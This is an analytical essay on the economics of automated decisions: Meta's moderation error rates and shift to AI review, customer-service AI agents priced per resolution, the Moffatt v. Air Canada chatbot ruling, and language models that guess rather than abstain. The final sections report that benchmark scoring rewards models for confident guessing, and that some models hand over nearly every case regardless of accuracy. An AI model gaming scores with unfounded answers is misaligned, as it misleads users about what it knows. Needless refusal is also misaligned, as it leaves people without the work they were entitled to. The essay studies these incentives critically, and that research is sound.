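Meta's moderation mistakes in the US halved by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* puts the reduction at more than 75%. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took the halving as a sign that the new approach could be working. But removals also fell, by as much as 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If removals and mistakes both halve, the remaining removals are no more accurate than before. Social Media Today makes the same objection, and Meta's *False Positive Volume* acknowledges that the number of mistakes depends on how much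 the company removes.

Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better measure. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. So accuracy probably improved, but that can explain only part of the drop in mistakes. If the error share fell from 15% to 9%, for example, and the number of removals stayed the same, mistakes would fall by 40%. To cut them by 75%, Meta would also have to remove less than half as much.

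Meta emphasizes that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post. The Post Millennial reports that, by Meta's own count, this amounted to 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day across the two.

Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. At first it found little change, apart from small increases in bullying and in violent and graphic content. The later figures for graphic content on Facebook, which partly come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), are less reassuring:

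| Quarter | Views of violent and graphic content, per 10,000 | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 6–7 | |
| Q1 2025 | About 9 | More sharing, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 19–20 | Largely new training and review methods, which changed how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 15–16 | Adjusted detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 20–21 | Events in the news |

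The rate roughly tripled in a year and a half, but Meta attributes much of the increase to better measurement and to events. Over the first half of 2026, the rate for adult nudity on Facebook fell from 10–11 views per 10,000 to 7–8, which Meta credits to large language models. None of these figures isolates the effect of the higher thresholds.

Meta rewrote some of its rules in January 2025, including those on hate speech. SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Beirut, points out that newly allowed posts no longer count towards prevalence, even if they offend as many people as before. Comparing the two periods would require judging posts from both under the same rules.

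The work of finding violations shifted to users. Social Media Today reports that the share of bullying that Meta detected before anyone reported it dropped by 20% over three quarters. Fewer authors lost harmless posts, and more users saw bullying before Meta acted on it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and Meta publishes no estimate of that.

### Too many posts to read

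Platforms reply that nobody could review everything. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021), a study by Facebook researchers, describes the largest platforms as handling billions of posts a day with thousands of reviewers. Lykouris and Weng cite 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023. To review every post, each reviewer would have to check four million a month, or about seven a second during working hours.

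If Facebook allowed ten seconds for each post, it would need about a million reviewers. Paying them $20 an hour would cost $40 billion a year. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which would make the reviewers' pay about a sixth of annual revenue if every quarter were the same. Meta might be able to afford that, but it would be a waste of money. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) audited Twitter and found that only 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, ten-second reviews of every post would cost about $19 for each hateful post found.

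Tonneau and colleagues' study of Twitter indicates how well a platform moderates content when software chooses which posts reviewers read. It started from all 375 million public tweets of one day in September 2022, shortly before Twitter changed hands. Trained native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Hateful tweets that were violent or had a large audience were just as likely to remain.

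Part of the difficulty is that hateful tweets are rare. In 10,000 tweets, a classifier that catches 95% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would flag about 28 hateful ones and 100 harmless ones, so nearly four out of five automatic removals would be wrong. The classifiers in the study had the same problem. So did GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, which found most of the hateful tweets but also flagged far too many harmless ones. Newer models may do better, although the people labelling the tweets agreed with each other only moderately.

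The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so a reviewer who starts at the top of the list finds hate far more often than one who reads tweets at random. In a simulation, Twitter's reported staff cut users' exposure to hate by about a quarter when they worked from the top of the list. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost 1.3% of annual revenue, or about $66 million. Doing so in all eight languages would have cost 7.9% of revenue.

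With the reported staff, moderation would have had a real effect in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. EFF has long made a similar complaint that Meta spends too little on other languages and relies on faulty software instead.

Platforms can therefore reasonably cite scale as a reason not to read everything, but it is a weak argument against hiring more reviewers. Tonneau and colleagues also compare the costs of moderation with legal penalties. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. If spending 1.3% of revenue on moderation removed the risk of a maximum fine, it would pay for itself whenever that risk was above 13% a year. Regulators have rarely come close to the maximum. Germany's earlier law allowed fines of €50 million, but the fines the study cites were €2 million for Facebook and about €5 million for Telegram,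 for reporting and procedural failures.

### What users and advertisers will put up with

The Twitter audit also hints at which errors a platform cares about. After allowing for other differences, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than ordinary tweets and adult content was 17 points more likely, while the difference for hate was close to zero. Software can recognize scams and nudity more easily, which explains some of this. Scams and nudity also drive away users and advertisers, whereas divisive posts often attract the attention that platforms sell.

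The evidence that users leave a platform when its moderation gets worse is weak, so platforms may not bear much of the loss from their own mistakes. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, in which filtering changed how visible offensive content was but not how users behaved. If that holds on other platforms, users' behavior does not depend on how carefully a platform filters.

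Advertisers have sometimes reacted more strongly. Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut its moderation staff, said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. But when more than 1,000 companies boycotted Facebook over hate speech in July 2020, its revenue for that quarter was still 22% higher than a year earlier. Facebook has millions of small advertisers, and few of them can find the same customers elsewhere.

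The January 2025 change had no visible effect on Meta's sales either. Its advertising revenue reached $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 27% from a year earlier, according to PPC Land (2026). This suggests that any lost revenue was too small to make Meta reconsider. It doesn't prove that advertisers were indifferent, because better ad targeting could have hidden some loss.

### What a review costs the reviewer

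Platforms hire many of their reviewers through contractors such as Accenture. In 2021 the New York Times reported that Accenture charged Facebook $50 or more an hour for a moderator in the US, while starting pay in some cities was $18. Facebook had set minimum rates in 2019, ranging from $18 in cities like Phoenix to $22 in San Francisco and New York, according to a Bloomberg report that Tonneau and colleagues cite. At $50 an hour, the 10 cents in the example buys about seven seconds of a moderator's time.

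The contractor's bill doesn't cover the harm the work can do to moderators, who may watch killings and child abuse for hours a day. Selena Scola, who had moderated Facebook posts in California, sued the company in 2018 after developing post-traumatic stress disorder. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to current and former moderators in four states, an average of about $4,600 for some 11,250 people before legal fees. Each would get at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could claim up to $50,000.

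Moderators in Kenya have had a harder time holding Meta legally responsible, because they worked for an outsourcing firm, Sama. Time magazine reported in 2022 that some of them earned as little as $1.50 an hour. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued both companies that year, and more than 180 others sued in 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, since it had no office in Kenya and didn't employ the moderators. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and let the cases proceed. Three months later, the Guardian reported that a Nairobi doctor had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of the moderators.

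A wage of $1.50 an hour doesn't seem to include much compensation for trauma. An economist might expect contractors to pay more for such work and pass the expense on to the platform, but that requires applicants to know what the work involves and to have other offers.

A rough calculation shows how much the omission could matter. Suppose a moderator reviews 100,000 posts a year, and one moderator in ten develops a condition each year that costs $50,000 in treatment and lost earnings. The harm averages 5 cents a post. But if only one post in 20 is disturbing enough to cause it, each review of such a post does $1 of harm. An author loses the same amount from a wrong removal in the earlier example, so software should decide all of these posts alone. A platform that pays only the 10 cents will keep sending them to people, so it defers too much.

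### Replacing the reviewers

That calculation supports one of Meta's reasons for relying more on AI. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use fewer outside contractors and give AI systems work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content". Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that has supplied moderators. People would still make the most consequential decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

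AI was doing half of Meta's content review in June, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). For some kinds of content, the company aimed to give AI more than 90% of the work by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). Both articles relay other outlets' reporting. The Financial Times' sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Employing 15,000 reviewers at $50 an hour would cost about $1.5 billion a year, so to save billions, Meta must have been spending more than that, perhaps because it also has people review ads.

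TikTok has cut its own employees as well as contractors' staff. In July 2026 it dismissed trust and safety workers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, its second round of such cuts in two years, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). In August it announced that it would close its Nashville office and lay off 250 employees (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*). In Dublin it planned to add 320 jobs but end up with about 300 fewer overall, which implies cutting around 620 existing jobs. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) describes lump sums that include a month's pay for each year of service.

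Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that the companies were also moving some of this work out of Ireland and Spain, so AI did not take over all of it. By November, dismissed TikTok moderators were contesting their treatment, and Elton (2026) asked in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* whether online safety would suffer.

Cheaper review should in principle mean more review. If a language model can reread a post for a tenth of a cent, a platform can afford to check posts that no person would ever have seen. Meta reports that in early tests, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta also says the AI covers languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier coverage was about 80 languages.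 Meta presumably chose favorable examples. Hate speech may well be harder for AI to review because its meaning depends more on context.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that no system will take over until it has consistently outperformed the existing process. This is the right test for *q*, but a software fault repeats the same mistake everywhere at once, whereas human reviewers make scattered mistakes. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals.

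A platform still needs some human decisions to train its software, and Lykouris and Weng's algorithm sends reviewers a few extra posts to provide them. Checking accuracy takes few people. To estimate a precision of 91% to within one percentage point, Meta would need to recheck about 3,150 randomly chosen removals. At a minute each and $50 an hour, that costs about $2,600. Repeating the check for ten kinds of violation in 80 languages would cost about $2.1 million, so a platform that has replaced its moderators could still afford to publish much more detailed error rates than Meta does.

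### Who pays for an appeal in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms pay part of the cost of checking their moderation decisions. If a platform removes a user's post or rejects a user's report, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may use software to help decide the complaint, but qualified staff must supervise the decision, and it can't be based on automation alone.

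This rule makes automatic removal slightly more expensive. If 3% of removals lead to a complaint, as on YouTube in 2020, and each complaint costs $1 to review, the rule adds 3 cents to the average removal. That is still cheaper than paying a person 10 cents to check each removal first. A platform therefore has reason to remove content automatically and wait for complaints, much as health insurers gain from reviewing only the refusals that patients appeal.

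Platforms correct many errors after users complain. According to the European Commission, users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions by early 2026, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them. As with insurance refusals, the error rate among all decisions is probably lower than among those appealed.

A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays the body's fee if the user wins, and can't recover its own costs if the user loses, unless the user acted in bad faith. When Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest of these bodies, opened in Dublin in 2024, it set its fees at €95 a case for the platform and €5 for the user, refundable if the user won.

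In its first transparency report, from September 2025, the Centre counted nearly 10,000 disputes, about 3,300 of them within its remit. It had decided more than 1,500 and found for the user in over three-quarters of them. That rate overstates how often platforms were wrong, because the Centre rules for the user by default when a platform fails to supply the disputed post. Across all the bodies, the Commission reports more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and says users won 52% of those that closed.

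At €95 each, 1,500 decisions cost the platforms about €142,500, which Meta alone earns in less than half a minute. The fee would matter only if many more people went to dispute bodies. If a tenth of Meta's 52.7 million wrongful removals in the third quarter of 2025 affected Europeans, and one in a hundred of those people had gone to a dispute body, the fees would have come to €5 million for the quarter. Even then, Meta could have kept the posts offline, because the bodies' decisions aren't binding.

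The platform usually pays the fee whether it wins or loses, so it pays for disputes in general and not only for its mistakes. A careful platform with angry users may pay more than a careless one whose users give up. Charging only for decisions that the body overturns would tie the fee to mistakes, but the body would then earn money only by ruling against platforms. Medicare gave the WISeR companies the same incentive, with the sides reversed.

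## Customer-service agents paid per resolved case

Companies that sell AI agents for customer service often earn a fee only if the agent settles the customer's question. If the agent hands the customer over to an employee, the vendor usually gets nothing, much as the WISeR companies get nothing for approving a treatment. The buyer, typically a shop or an airline, pays the employees who take over. The customer bears most of the loss from a wrong answer.

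Fin, the best-known of these agents, launched in 2023 at 99 cents per resolution. Its maker, Intercom, has since renamed itself Fin, and Salesforce agreed in June 2026 to buy the company for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026).

### What counts as a resolution

Fin still costs 99 cents per resolved conversation. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. The second case, which the company calls an "assumed resolution", includes customers who give up in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands them over. For buyers who use Fin with another company's support software, 24 hours of silence is enough to count as a resolution, according to Fin. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says that Intercom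 charges only when a customer confirms that the answer worked, but Fin's help pages contradict this.

Buyers don't pay for greetings, spam or conversations in which Fin asked a question and the customer never replied. If a customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, the company cancels the charge, even in a later billing period. However, some buyers have Fin collect information before a handover. For them, a conversation still counts as resolved if the customer asks for a person and then goes silent without giving the information. This seems to conflict with the company's general promise not to charge when a customer asks for a person.

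Since March 12, 2026, Intercom has also charged for some handovers. According to the company, a buyer pays 99 cents when Fin completes a procedure that the buyer designed to end with a handover to an employee, such as gathering the details of a disputed payment for the billing team. Handovers remain free when Fin can't help or the customer asks for a person.

Fin's maker gains a lot from a higher resolution rate. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, report that the company expected each resolution to cost it $1.21 at launch, when Fin resolved about 35% of conversations. That is about 42 cents per conversation, whether or not Fin resolves it. If that cost stayed the same, today's resolution rate of about 65% would lower the cost per resolution to 65 cents, turning a 22-cent loss on each 99-cent resolution into a 34-cent profit. The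 company can raise the rate by improving Fin's answers, but also by having Fin hand fewer conversations to people.

### One doubtful question

Suppose a customer asks a camera shop whether a charger is safe for an old camera. The agent is inclined to say yes, with a 50% chance of being wrong. An employee would get it right, at a cost to the shop of $6. If the agent is wrong, half of customers notice in time and write back, and an employee then sorts out the problem. The other half ruin a $60 battery, say nothing and shop elsewhere, which costs the shop $20 in future profit. (All these figures are invented, and the example ignores waiting.)

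| | Agent answers | Agent hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's expected fee | $0.74 | $0 |
| Shop's expected cost, including the fee | $7.24 | $6.00 |
| Customer's expected loss | $15.00 | $0 |

The vendor does better if the agent answers, while the shop and the customer do better if it hands over. The vendor would still want an answer if the chance of error were 90%, because some of the misled customers never write back. The shop would want a handover above a 40% chance of error. If all costs count, the right cutoff is about 18%. (The total leaves out the fee, which only moves money from the shop to the vendor, and the lost sales, which go to another shop.)

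So the shop is also too willing to let the agent answer, because most of the loss falls on the customer. The gap between the shop's preferred cutoff and the right one widens if employees cost more. Eoghan McCabe, the chief executive of Fin's maker, puts the full cost of having a person resolve a case at $26. At that price, this shop would never want a handover, although the right cutoff would be 60%.

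Buyers can limit the vendor's control by writing their own rules for when Fin must hand a conversation to a person. By default, Fin does so when it can't answer, when the customer asks for a person, or when it detects frustration. These defaults are more cautious than you would expect from the vendor's fee alone. But the vendor also trains the model and decides how confident it must be before it answers, which buyers can't easily check.

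### Terms that move the threshold

Canceling the charge for reopened cases helps less than it seems to. It reduces what the vendor earns from a wrong answer, but never below the zero it earns from a handover. Other terms can give the vendor a reason to hand over:

| What the vendor earns | Chance of error above which it prefers a handover |
|---|---|
| 99 cents per resolution, nothing if the customer comes back | None |
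| The same, minus $4 for each wrong answer a customer reports | 40% |
| The same, minus $10 for each wrong answer a customer reports | 18% |
| 99 cents per resolution and 79 cents per handover | 40% |
| 99 cents whoever resolves the case | Just above zero |
| A fixed fee per conversation | No preference |

A $4 penalty would make the vendor's threshold match the shop's, and a $10 penalty would make it match the right threshold. The penalties have to be several times the fee because only half of the wrong answers are discovered. Penalties also give the vendor a reason to dispute what counts as wrong.

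Paying for handovers avoids most of those disputes. At 79 cents per handover, the vendor still prefers to answer easy questions, which earn it 99 cents. The shop would have to check that handovers were useful, for example by asking the employee whether the agent had passed on the right details. Otherwise the vendor could collect 79 cents for doing very little. Fin uses a limited version of this. It charges as much for a planned handover as for a resolution, but only where the buyer has asked for a handover, so the vendor can't earn the fee when the agent simply gives up.

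Zendesk, a large competitor, went further in November 2026 by introducing a plan that costs from 99 cents for each issue resolved "whether by AI, a human, or both", according to *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90%* (Tutova, 2026). That removes the reward for having the AI answer when in doubt. It could even encourage handovers, since the buyer pays the employee and a handover makes it more likely that somebody resolves the issue.

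Under its older plans, Zendesk charges $1.50 for a resolution bought in advance and $2 otherwise. It charges nothing when the agent hands the conversation to a person. After 72 hours without a reply, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent solved the problem. Zendesk doesn't charge for conversations that fail this check. A check of the text should catch an evasive answer or an angry last message, but is less likely to catch a clear, polite answer that is false.

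Other vendors charge whether or not the case is resolved. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists its agent at $2 per conversation or 10 cents per action, such as looking up an order. With per-conversation pricing, Salesforce gains nothing if the agent keeps a case instead of handing it to a person, but with per-action pricing it earns a little more for each extra step the agent tries.

Decagon sells its agents per conversation or per resolution. Jiang (2024), in *Pricing the AI Agent Economy*, argues that charging per conversation removes the incentive "to push partial resolutions", and says that the vast majority of Decagon's customers choose it. Intercom's *Building outcome-based pricing for Fin for Sales* reports that no buyers in the company's own research preferred to pay for activity. Each finding favours the pricing model that the company mainly sells. HubSpot, a maker of marketing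 and sales software, moved towards Intercom's view in April 2026, when it replaced its charge of $1 per conversation with one of 50 cents per resolved conversation.

With a fixed fee, the vendor's main reason to care about accuracy is the risk of losing the contract, and that can be a strong reason. Suppose a buyer has 10,000 conversations a month and Fin resolves 65% of them. If computing costs 10 cents per conversation, two more years of the contract are worth about $130,000 to the vendor. A wrong answer that raises the chance of cancellation by just one in 33,000 would then cost the vendor as much, on average, as the $4 penalty.

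Buyers can penalise a vendor for wrong answers only if they know which answers were wrong. The resolution rate is easiest for them to see, and a buyer who cancels because that rate is too low pushes the vendor towards answering more. CallSphere, a rival vendor, writes that Intercom offers large customers a $1 million guarantee tied to a resolution rate of 65%. If so, the guarantee gives Intercom another reason to avoid handing customers over to people.

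The rate also depends on how it is defined. Zendesk used to count only resolutions that passed its check, but since May 2026 the automation rate it shows buyers has also included conversations that end in silence and fail the check. If 500 of 1,000 conversations pass and another 200 end in silence and fail, Zendesk bills for only the 500 but reports a rate of 70%, compared with 50% under the old definition.

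### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, matched human agents on customer satisfaction and cut repeat inquiries by 25%. The company expected profits to rise by $40 million that year.

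Judging from these figures, the conversations were probably mostly simple. If an agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents would have spent less than three minutes on each conversation. If that month was typical, the expected gain was about $1.45 per conversation, a small fraction of McCabe's $26. If each handover to an employee cost the camera shop $1.45, the shop's own cutoff and the right one would both be just under 5%.

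In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had weighed too heavily in how the company organized its customer service and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. Chum (2026), in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, draws the lesson that complicated cases still need experts. (The headline of that article has Klarna laying off 700 employees, but Klarna gave the number as a measure of the assistant's workload.)

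In November 2025, Klarna said its assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The company kept the assistant and paid for more people to work alongside it, as one would expect if the assistant had been passing too few of the harder cases to people.

Klarna ran the assistant itself rather than paying a vendor per resolution. It saved on staff immediately, while dissatisfied customers leave gradually and rarely explain why. The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence of quality than customers' silence would be, because it reflects how many people had to come back, although it misses those who gave up.

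Most published results for AI agents that answer customers alone come from the companies that sell or use them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a large independent study, covers a different arrangement, in which software suggests replies and a person decides what to send. It followed 5,172 human support agents as their employer introduced such a tool in stages. With the tool, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and customers asked to speak to a manager less often. The least experienced agents gained most, while the best ones became slightly faster and their quality fell slightly. This supports using AI to help the reviewer, but it doesn't show how often an AI agent working alone should hand a case to a person.

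### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights at full price. The airline then refused the refund because its policy, stated on a page linked in the chatbot's message, did not allow applications after travel.

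In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot's statements accurate. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

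Air Canada had to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, got the decision 15 months after booking the first flight.

Few people would go to that trouble. Suppose such a case takes 20 hours and has an 80% chance of success. Moffatt could expect to gain about $525, or $26 an hour, after allowing for the $125 in fees that a loser doesn't get back. The customer with a $60 battery could expect little more than $1 an hour.

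If only one misled traveler in 50 brings a claim and wins, the airline pays an average of $13 for a mistake that costs each traveler $651. Having an employee answer instead costs $6, so the chatbot should hand over any question like Moffatt's when its chance of being wrong is above about 1%. An airline that considered only damages would set the cutoff at 46%. The case was reported around the world, and the embarrassment probably hurt Air Canada more than the award did, but the next airline to lose a similar case will attract less attention.

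A vendor paid per resolution would probably have kept its fee, because Moffatt believed the answer and left satisfied. Moffatt complained later, through a refund form and emails, but Fin's terms cancel a charge only when the customer returns to the same conversation.

### The right to reach a person

Some laws now require companies to let customers reach a person. California's AB 578 requires food delivery platforms to do this when automation can't solve a customer's problem, according to *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human* (Morehouse, 2026). Since June 2026, European Union rules have let people buying financial services online ask for a person if the seller uses a chatbot. Spain passed a broader law in December 2025 that entitles customers of large companies to speak to a person and limits how long they wait on the phone.

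A second California bill, AB 1609, proposed a general right to reach a person in 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, apart from certain utilities. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill would require a button in every chatbot that leads to a person, a wait of no more than 15 minutes during business hours, and no more than an hour in total on hold by phone. Customers could not sue to enforce it. The bill's sponsor was the Communications Workers of America, a union whose members would presumably benefit from the extra jobs.

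An earlier draft set the limit at five minutes. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected that this was too rigid. Demand for help comes in surges, and a company that must answer everyone within five minutes has to pay staff who are idle for much of the day. The longer limit partly addresses that objection. In a survey Zendesk commissioned, 84% of consumers said help from a person should always be available, though the survey doesn't show how much more they would pay for it.

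A button for reaching a person lets the customer, rather than the software, decide when to hand over. Under Fin's terms, the vendor loses its 99-cent fee each time a customer does this, so unless a law prevents it, the vendor has a reason to make the button hard to find. The right to reach a person is most useful to customers who can tell that an answer is bad. Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot, and spoke to an Air Canada employee by phone the same day. The employee quoted the reduced fare of about $380, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against applying for it after travel.

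## Language models that guess instead of abstaining

A customer-service AI can pass a hard question to an employee, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually have nobody to pass it to, so they can either answer or abstain by saying that they don't know. If the model guesses wrong, the user bears the loss, but the developer may still gain because most tests used to compare models have rewarded guessing.

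### Why guessing wins

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Two models can each reliably answer 600 of its 1,000 questions. On the other 400, one model abstains and the other guesses, with a 20% chance of being right each time. The first scores 600, while the second scores about 680 but gives about 320 wrong answers. Since wrong answers lose no points, guessing is the best policy however small the chance of being right.

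Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to explain why models keep producing hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. They start with the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a vast body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of all the birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

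Developers could then train the model to say "I don't know", but they also want it to score well on tests. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for that answer. The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer that included some made-up information. The researchers argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't change much as long as a model loses points on all the others for abstaining.

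### A penalty of t/(1 − t)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes keeping the existing tests but changing how they are scored. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a target *t*. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. If a model has confidence *C* in its answer, its expected score for answering is *C* − 9(1 − *C*) = 10*C* − 9, which is positive only if *C* is above 90%. At 95% confidence, answering gains half a point on average, and at 85% it loses half a point. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1, a target of 75% means a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and a target of zero means no penalty, as on an ordinary test.

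The penalty corresponds to the error loss in the cost rule. If a right answer is worth $1 to a user and a wrong one costs $9, that user wants a model that answers only when it is more than 90% confident. Kalai and colleagues concede that real harms vary too much between users for any test to reproduce, so they want the confidence target stated in the question. A model could then adjust to each target, whereas no single model would suit everyone if the penalty were unstated.

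The right penalty for a wrong answer is sometimes close to zero. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, points out that attempts that might fail are useful in work such as coding new features. A programmer who runs the code soon finds out whether it works.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, that penalizes wrong answers. At launch, the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses one point and a right answer earns one, so a model should answer whenever its confidence is above 50%.

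The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and gives the share of those on which it answered wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. The rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) therefore doesn't mean that 59% of its answers were false. The table puts the rates next to accuracy, using also Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026):

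| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | About 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65–79 | 12–21 | 9–14 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

(Fable's rate and Opus's accuracy follow from their published scores. Astra's range follows from its rank, since only Fable was more accurate.)

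Fable guesses at a higher rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it knows more. Argon has the lowest guessing rate of these five and also the fewest right answers. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, presumably because it declines most questions. The rate also depends on settings. Carbon's is 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium.

Which model is best depends on the penalty. Applying Kalai and colleagues' penalties to the same answers gives these rough scores:

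| Points lost per wrong answer | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Carbon | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 | 67 | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 43 | 13 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | −29 | −91 | 16 | 29 |

With a penalty of 9, Fable, Carbon and Argon rank in the reverse of their order on an ordinary test. A model told to expect that penalty might abstain more often, so the bottom rows show these models' default behavior, not the best they could do.

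### Asking a person

AI agents that work inside a company can often ask a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured how readily eight models do so. They use the cost rule and assume that waiting costs nothing and the reviewer is always right. If an error costs four times as much as asking, the agent should therefore ask whenever its confidence is below 75%.

The models had to predict decisions and judgements that people had already made, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether a Wikipedia comment was toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. To separate a model's willingness to ask from its opinion of itself, the prompt included an accuracy figure from a simple statistical rule, for example that 91% of applicants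 with a credit score above 700 were approved. The implied threshold is the accuracy at which a model hands over half its cases. The last column shows what an error would have to cost, as a multiple of the cost of asking, to justify that threshold:

| Model | Implied threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
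| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted trend, the model would hand over most cases even with perfect accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold, and OpenAI's two models were 38 points apart. All eight models are weaker than the leading models of late 2026, whose thresholds could be quite different, so a company would have to measure them.

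Without the accuracy figure, the models had to rely on their own estimates, and they were overconfident in 66% of the combinations tested. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate was 80% on average, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and as much as 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

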